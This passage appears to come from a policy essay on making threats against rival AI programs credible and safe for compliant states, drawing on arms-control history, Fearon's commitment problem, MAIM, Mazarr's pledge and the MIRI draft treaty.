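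Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. The cheater's dilemma made past lies hard to correct, and inspections could also endanger Saddam Hussein. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

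Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly stocked its forces were.

The Soviet Union and the United States got around the problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," then realized that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty let inspectors watch one production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of permitted missiles. Both governments accepted that some violations could escape notice.

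AI makes the trade-off harsher in some respects. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive when the forbidden thing is small, quick to produce and hard to distinguish from something ordinary, and autonomous research can be all three. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly the same and inspecting one reveals the other. They think an IAEA-style inspection agency for AI models would be fundamentally flawed, because inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other forces, while inspecting a model's algorithms and training data could reveal a great deal.

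In the earlier model, exposure raises the damage from a strike on a compliant program. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, complying is worth −2 to the target and defying is worth −10, so it complies. Suppose inspectors learn enough about the site that a strike on the compliant program would do 150 in damage to the target instead of 100. Complying is now worth −17, so the target prefers to defy, even though the coercer is no more likely to attack.

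Disclosure can also lead the coercer to ask for more. Suppose a state opens its laboratories to prove that its researchers still review the experiments its agents propose. The inspectors confirm this, but they also discover that the agents are far better than anyone abroad had thought, or that the laboratory trained its latest model with half the expected computing power. Although the state has complied, its rival may now conclude that the line is too high, or that a program this capable could cross it in a week. The honest disclosure will then have raised q. A promise not to lower the line for a fixed term helps prevent a new formal demand, but the coercer will still know what the inspectors found.

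Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from the seismologists. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

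Daley then imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centers and their power supplies are visible, and chips could use cryptography to show how much they have been used without revealing what for. A joint secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and ask for controlled access if something looked wrong.

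His main worry is that better AI analysis would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records. A log that is safe to hand over this year might reveal a training method when analyzed with next year's models. If the two sides limit what the records show, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more intrusive checks.

Daley's scheme also works only if both sides expect any lead to be temporary. A state that thinks its lead could become permanent has little reason to share warnings. According to RAND, such a state is also the most tempted to attack, so monitoring may be hardest to arrange where a compliant rival needs it most.

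Inspectors would need to see less to check Daley's declared training runs than to check a rule that counts agents and human reviewers, because they can measure computing without examining the research. A coercer that wants few false alarms might therefore accept a cruder limit if the target can safely prove it has complied.

### What should happen before a strike

A single flag is usually wrong, but a missed breach may be serious, so the coercer needs a low-stakes way to respond to a single flag. The most obvious is to ask the rival about it. The timetable below is one way to get from a first suspicion to a decision, using the ten days' warning from the specimen promise.

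| Day | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The coercer asks about a named project and shows some of its evidence. The target pauses the project. | One check |
| 5 | The target's answer is due. | |
| 5 to 12 | If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the coercer gets extra access of a kind both sides agreed on beforehand. | |
| 12 to 14 | The coercer drops the matter or declares a breach. | A second, independent check and the approval of the head of government |
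| 14 to 24 | The target has ten days to stop the project. The coercer may impose penalties that it can undo. | |
| 24 | The coercer may act against that project alone. | |

The coercer has to ask a suspected program a specific question. A violator can simply answer yes to "Are you complying?", but an innocent laboratory can use its records to show what a particular cluster did for three weeks in May. Sharing some of the evidence also helps, as it did when American and British officials played Libya a recording of its own dealings. Because this could expose its sources, the coercer might show the evidence only to the secretariat.

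Before any dispute starts, the two sides should agree on a list of ways to give the coercer extra access, perhaps a sensor, a sample of chip records or a supervised visit. A target that refuses one option could then offer another. Iraq had reasons unrelated to weapons for keeping inspectors out of its palaces, and a state might have reasons unrelated to cheating for keeping them out of a data center that also serves its army. The coercer should treat a refusal of every option as evidence of cheating, but not a refusal of one.

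A visit also works as a third check. After two checks, about one strike in five would still hit a compliant program. If the visit were no more accurate than monitoring from a distance, adding it would reduce that to about one in forty, but the state would miss 27 percent of breaches.

The penalties between days 14 and 24 could include holding back chip shipments or suspending a trade deal. The coercer can reverse these within a week if it turns out to be wrong, but it can't restore a destroyed building or a researcher's trust. The specimen promise rules out interrupting a compliant project by cyberattack, even briefly, though that might also seem reversible.

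After each case, whether or not it ended in a strike, the secretariat should determine whether the flag was correct and tell both governments. Over time, these findings would replace the invented error rates with real ones. If two flags in three proved false, the coercer would have grounds to demand better evidence from its own agencies before asking the next question.

The procedure weakens the threat because it gives a violator 24 days to hide its work or copy its models elsewhere. In the running example, if the procedure cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1, p can fall by about nine percentage points and the target will be as willing to comply as before. If the warning lowers p by more than that, the target becomes less willing to comply.

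The pause on day 0 limits the loss. It would also delay an innocent program only slightly. With one review a year, a one-in-ten chance of a false flag and a twelve-day pause, the program would lose about a day of work a year on average. A coercer could abuse the pause by raising questions just to slow a rival down, so the two sides would need a yearly limit on questions. They would probably haggle over that limit much as Khrushchev and Washington haggled over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

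In a six-month recursion, 24 days is about an eighth of the time available, but a two-week recursion, which some of MAIM's critics fear, would be over before the coercer could declare a breach. To guard against this, the coercer could require proof of the pause within hours, from the chips themselves, and withdraw protection from any project that failed to provide it. This would be better than an emergency clause that let the coercer skip steps when time was short, because the RAND exercises suggest that the officials who most want to strike are also the ones most convinced that time is short. If nobody can supply proof that quickly, the two sides would have to rely on the earlier line that a coercer fearing a fast recursion would need anyway.

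## Making the promise costly to break

All these checks depend on the coercer wanting to keep its word. It may want to when it makes the promise but not five years later, when its own AI has moved far ahead. By then, the state it promised to spare would need the promise most and could do little about a betrayal.

### The state that complies and falls behind

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the standard account of this problem. War is costly, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one of them will later have a reason to break the settlement and nobody can stop it from doing so.

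A simple version of his model shows how this leads to war. A rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. Both value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so controlling all of it forever is worth 10. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything. War would also do 2 worth of damage to the declining state, so fighting is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to it.

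Next year the rising state will have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting will be worth only 1 to the declining state. The rising state can then take 90 percent of the prize every year, because the declining state will do no better by fighting. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this year to avoid war, the declining state can expect only 1.9 in total, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights. An even split forever would be worth 5 to each side, but the rising state can't commit itself to keeping that split once it is strong enough to get more.

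In Fearon's account of preventive war, neither state is greedy or misinformed. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger," not an attack. In an AI bargain where only the target holds back, the target is the declining state. A promise not to sabotage its program doesn't address this fear, because a coercer with far better AI could keep the promise and still dictate terms over trade or Taiwan.

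Pauly gives the example of Hawaii, which grew weaker by making a deal. After it signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A state that stayed below the line and bought its rival's more advanced AI services could face similar pressure.

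In the earlier model, a one-sided bargain can break down within a few years. With L at 100, V at 200 and p at 0.7, the right side of the inequality is 60. Suppose the target's program is worth 40 in the first year and the target puts q, the chance of a strike despite compliance, at 0.1. The left side is 96, so the target complies. Each year that the coercer pulls ahead, the program loses 10 in value, and q rises by 0.05 because the target has less power to punish a betrayal. The left side falls to about 81 in the second year, 66 in the third and 53 in the fourth, when the target defies.

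It might not wait that long. V would also shrink, because a state that has fallen behind is less likely to win a race it starts late. Leaders who expect this have a reason to defy at the start, while they still have a chance of winning.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, uses Fearon's argument to warn of a significant risk of war as one state nears superintelligence. That warning may be too strong for nuclear powers, because the declining state in the example above would stop preferring war if the damage to it exceeded 4. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing strength was enough to cause the First World War, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one. But a state can defy an AI threat by racing in secret, which would harm it much less than war, so the commitment problem could wreck an AI bargain without starting a war.

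### A line that binds both sides

Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own strength, because that may save it from attack. A coercer can likewise make its promise more believable by accepting the same limit as the target. The target's program then loses value more slowly, the target keeps its power to punish a betrayal for longer, and if the coercer exceeds the limit, the target is free to exceed it too.

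Such a coercer has to give up some of its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only China paused, the gap would roughly double in that time. Either government would therefore find it hard to accept pausing alone for even a year.

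The balance between the two sides can still shift under a shared limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years under a cap on computing, a developer could do with the permitted amount what once took nine times as much, and the side with better researchers would gain the most. Their draft therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. A shared limit also preserves whatever gap existed when the two sides agreed to it, so the state that is behind may still feel cheated.

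Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive war, in first strikes, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. AI research probably affects future bargaining power too. A government that gives up some of it is less able to resist the next demand, so AI restraint is harder to bargain over than, say, a fishing quota.

### Public pledges and the promise not to invade Cuba

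Even a coercer that accepts the same line may later want to break its promise, so a target will ask what the coercer would lose by doing so. A public pledge is the easiest assurance to give. Pauly notes that even promises that don't constrain a government bring more cooperation than no promises. Breaking a pledge can embarrass a leader at home and abroad, but he adds that some of the leader's own public may want the target punished whatever it does, and secret sabotage may bring no embarrassment. A pledge barely weakens the threat, since it covers only states that comply.

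The best-known example is John F. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. In October 1962 the United States threatened to invade Cuba and destroy the Soviet missiles there. On October 27 Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to lift the naval blockade and "to give assurances against an invasion of Cuba." In return, the Soviet Union had to remove the weapons under United Nations supervision and agree not to send more. Khrushchev accepted the next day. Kennedy's brother Robert had also privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they left about six months later.

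In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more than the missile trade, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. Historians working in Russian archives found that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter, which offered the pledge but did not mention the trade. This suggests that Khrushchev thought the pledge worth taking when war was close, but it doesn't show how far he trusted it.

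The pledge never became a treaty. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, so one of Kennedy's conditions went unmet. At a press conference on November 20, Kennedy added the condition that Cuba not export "aggressive Communist purposes." Even so, the United States did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. In August 1970 the Soviet government asked whether the understanding still stood, and Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, confirmed that it did. Weeks later the White House invoked it to object to a submarine base the Soviet Union was building at Cienfuegos, and the work stopped.

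Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba did not rule out other attacks, and in June 1963 he approved a CIA program to sabotage Cuban power plants, refineries and railways. A government could likewise promise not to bomb a rival's data centers, then keep damaging them by other means without technically breaking its word.

Cuba was not a party to the exchange in which Kennedy pledged not to invade, and it could not have enforced the pledge. But the Soviet Union could have answered an invasion, for example by moving against West Berlin. That risk probably gave the United States more reason to keep the promise than anything Kennedy said in public.

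### Treaties and the list that India and Pakistan exchange

A treaty is written down and usually requires notice before a state leaves, so a new government finds it harder to disown than a speech. It also gives other states clearer grounds for complaint. But Russia's attacks on Ukraine after the Budapest Memorandum show that a state can still break a signed promise.

India and Pakistan have kept a narrower agreement for 35 years. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On December 31, 1988, the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it came into force on January 27, 1991. Each promises to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's installations, which include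 reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. On January 1 each year, each government must tell the other the latitude and longitude of every site. The agreement does not provide for inspections or penalties.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. India struck Pakistani air bases, and rumors spread that it had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied this, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. Relations were still frozen on January 1, 2026, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026). That day the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear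 Installations and Facilities* (2026). India's foreign ministry counted it as the 35th consecutive exchange, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

This is a good record, but an AI bargain would face a harder test. Neither country had to give up a program to earn the protection, so neither had to worry about whether the other was cheating. An attack on a reactor could also spread radiation across their shared border and provoke a similar attack in return, and both countries have openly had nuclear weapons since their 1998 tests. So they might have left each other's reactors alone without any agreement. The lists are also secret, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are.

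Some of the drafting would still suit an AI agreement. The words "encouraging" and "indirectly" cover attacks through allies and proxies, which a simple promise not to attack would leave out. The list also establishes in advance which buildings are protected. A list of data centers would reveal little, because the large ones are hard to hide.

A coercer could not copy the whole agreement, though, because India and Pakistan promise to leave a site alone whatever happens inside it. A state that gave every data center that protection would have nothing left to threaten. The coercer would have to list only some sites, or say what activity would take a site off the list.

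### Stages, deadlines and deposits

Libya delivered nearly everything in the first few months and then waited years for its rewards. In a staged exchange, each side instead hands over one part and waits for the other before going on. For example, the target could open one data center to inspection every three months, and the coercer could respond each time by opening one of its own and releasing a batch of chips it has withheld. If the coercer sabotages a compliant program, it loses the chance to inspect the remaining sites, and the target has exposed only those it has already opened.

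The coercer has less to lose by cheating with each stage and nothing to lose at the last one, so the exchange should continue indefinitely. This is easier to arrange for AI than for disarmament, because the target has to keep holding back for as long as the line matters. The lists that India and Pakistan exchange each year work this way, since either government can stop sending them. However, staging makes the threat less useful to the coercer, because the target keeps most of its secrets through the early rounds and a government that means to cheat can collect several batches of chips first.

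Pauly suggests that governments put expiry dates on sanctions, so that relief comes by default and no politician has to be seen rewarding an adversary. A coercer's legal authority to sabotage AI projects could likewise expire every year unless the head of government renewed it. A rival might try to time its breach for when the authority had lapsed, so the leader would have to be able to renew it within hours.

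In Pauly's view, an ideal threat can no longer hurt the target once it complies. The American tariff law of 1890 ended the advantage that Hawaiian sugar had over other foreign sugar and subsidized growers in the United States. The islands fell into a depression, and many planters came to favor annexation, which would have ended the harm automatically by giving them the subsidy too. Similarly, a state threatening an AI program might ask the target to split one giant cluster of chips among many ordinary data centers. No single building would then be worth attacking, and the coercer would have time to react if the target began bringing the chips back together. But scattered chips are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues instead want any cluster larger than 16 leading chips of 2025 (about $500,000 worth) to be in a monitored facility, which helps inspectors but also keeps the targets for sabotage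 together.

Outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's safety, as Pauly notes. States have no such guarantor above them, but a coercer could leave money or chips with a neutral government, which would hand the deposit to the target if an agreed panel found that the coercer had sabotaged a compliant program.

If wrecking a compliant rival were worth $50 billion to the coercer, and the panel could identify the culprit only one time in four, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion to deter the coercer. A deposit that large would also weaken the threat, because the coercer could lose it after a justified strike. If the panel wrongly blamed the coercer after one in ten such strikes, each would carry an expected penalty of $20 billion. A coercer that thought it was close to becoming the only state with superintelligence would probably forfeit any sum. The holder of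 the deposit must also be able to resist the coercer. Qatar could not when Washington asked it to refreeze Iran's money in 2023.

### Bargains between equals

These devices do little against a coercer that no longer fears the target. Pauly argues that threats between equals should be more reassuring than threats by the strong against the weak, because either side can punish the other for cheating. He calls such bargains "mutually renegable." He also suspects that promises are harder to believe in a world with a single dominant power, since no other power can check it.

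The ability to hit back makes the coercer more reluctant to strike anyone, including a state that has crossed the line, so the two sides could trust each other's restraint without fearing each other's threats. In the running example with K at 40, the target complies when p is 0.7 and q is 0.3. If fear of retaliation halved both, the left side of the inequality would be 54 and the right side 130, and the target would defy.

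The bargain survives only if retaliation discourages strikes on compliant programs much more than strikes on defiant ones. There is some reason to expect this, because a government that believes it will be subjugated if a rival breaches the deal will put up with a lot of retaliation to stop the breach, but it has much less to gain from damaging a program that doesn't threaten it. If the chance of a strike on a compliant program (q) fell to 0.05 and the chance of a strike on a defiant one (p) fell only to 0.65, the target would have a clear incentive to comply.

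For the United States and China, the argument mostly holds today, because each has nuclear weapons and a large AI program that the other could damage. The argument would fail if one side's strike could remove the other's power to respond. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a shootout, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In most repeated dealings, people cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect the other side to cheat back. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings protects neither man. Similarly, if one well-timed act of sabotage let the attacker reach superintelligence first, the victim might never be able to retaliate. Sabotage that the victim can't trace creates a milder version of the same problem.

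The two countries could try to directly protect their ability to hit back. Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches", which would let each government permanently shut off the other's large clusters of chips. They suggest this to discourage withdrawal from a treaty, but it would also discourage betrayal, provided that a government could still use its switch after its own clusters had been shut off. The threat would also be more credible, since neither side would need spies or bombers to carry it out. But a false alarm could then destroy years of work in minutes.

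A weaker state can't offer its rival a fair exchange of vulnerabilities. It may instead have a strong patron, as Cuba did, or make something the coercer can't easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Most states have neither, but they could still benefit if the great powers held each other to the same rule about third countries. Their safety would then depend on disputes between other governments. Otherwise, their remaining option is Pauly's concession gamble.

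### Dropping the threat

Each device either does too little to deter the coercer from breaking its promise or weakens the threat. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes giving up the threat but keeping the promise. The United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington would adopt this as official doctrine. The two could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others.

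Mazarr doesn't expect the pledge to be enough on its own. He wants the United States to have good intelligence about foreign AI programs and to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Above all, he wants it to build resilience by dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure and preparing society to work through disruption. An attacker should expect to fail and then suffer retaliation. He thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first.

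MAIM and Mazarr's resilience program have opposite security requirements. MAIM needs AI projects that rivals can watch and disrupt, though *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the projects must also be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists. If Mazarr's program succeeded, governments could no longer disrupt each other's projects, and MAIM would stop working. Mazarr would count that as a success, but Hendrycks and Khoja would think nothing was left to stop a dash for superintelligence.

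Mazarr's case depends on progress being gradual and uneven, so that power shifts too slowly for the declining state to gain much by acting early. He reported that neither government seemed to expect a sudden, decisive moment, but he allows that a single clear threshold could change their minds. The pace matters because, as Fearon's example shows, a large, quick shift in power can make even a well-meant pledge worthless to the declining state.

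### What a compliant state could rely on

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the threat but makes it part of a treaty. Its limits on AI training apply equally to the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI models. A government that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it.

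Under Article XII, a government with credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the limits may take "Protective Actions," from cyberattacks to air strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, sanctions and other measures must come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, name the assets it is targeting and state what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each attack and can respond to an improper one with sanctions or other measures.

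The table sets out what a state that stayed below the line would have under each arrangement.

| | Mazarr's pledge | MAIM | The MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What protects its program | A formal commitment, its own defenses and retaliation | Its rival's judgment that the program is no threat, and retaliation | Written limits, a complaints procedure and review of any attack |
| What it must reveal | Nothing | Enough for rivals to see that it is below the line | Its chips, its larger training runs and some of its researchers' work |
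| What holds back its rival's AI | Nothing | The threat of sabotage | The same limits and the same threat |
| What it can do after a mistaken strike | Retaliate | Retaliate | Complain to the council |

The treaty gives a compliant state the clearest rules, but the last row shows a weakness. The parties agree not to retaliate against attacks that meet the conditions, and the government that launched the attack sits on the council that reviews it. The draft requires consensus for inspections and amendments. If a finding of misuse also required consensus, the attacker could block it. China and the United States would then have given up the threat of retaliation, which is part of what makes bargains between equals believable. Smaller states would start with no seat on the council.

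Leaving is also difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even then, the others may attack it if they find evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these terms because one departure could restart the race. But under them, a state betrayed by the others could not simply return to the position it held before joining.

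Under Mazarr's pledge, a state doesn't have to prove anything, so it avoids the risks of opening its laboratories to a rival. It can still rely on its own defenses if the promise turns out to be false. But it can't count on its rival to stay within any limit, so its position could collapse even if its data centers were safe. MAIM offers some protection against a rival's breakout and doesn't require a signed agreement or much trust. Its promise to compliant states is the vaguest of the three, though, because the rival decides what counts as a threat.

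For now, MAIM's defenders have the more practical proposal. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and Mazarr's pledge would have to overcome the distrust between the two governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question what might turn a standoff over sabotage into a verified agreement, and suggests credible promises of non-aggression as one possibility. The two governments could start by exchanging, every January, a list of ordinary data centers that run no frontier research and that neither will sabotage. A coercer would give up almost nothing by sparing these, so a few years of compliance would prove little about whether it would spare frontier laboratories. But both governments would have a record to point to before either had to make that harder promise.
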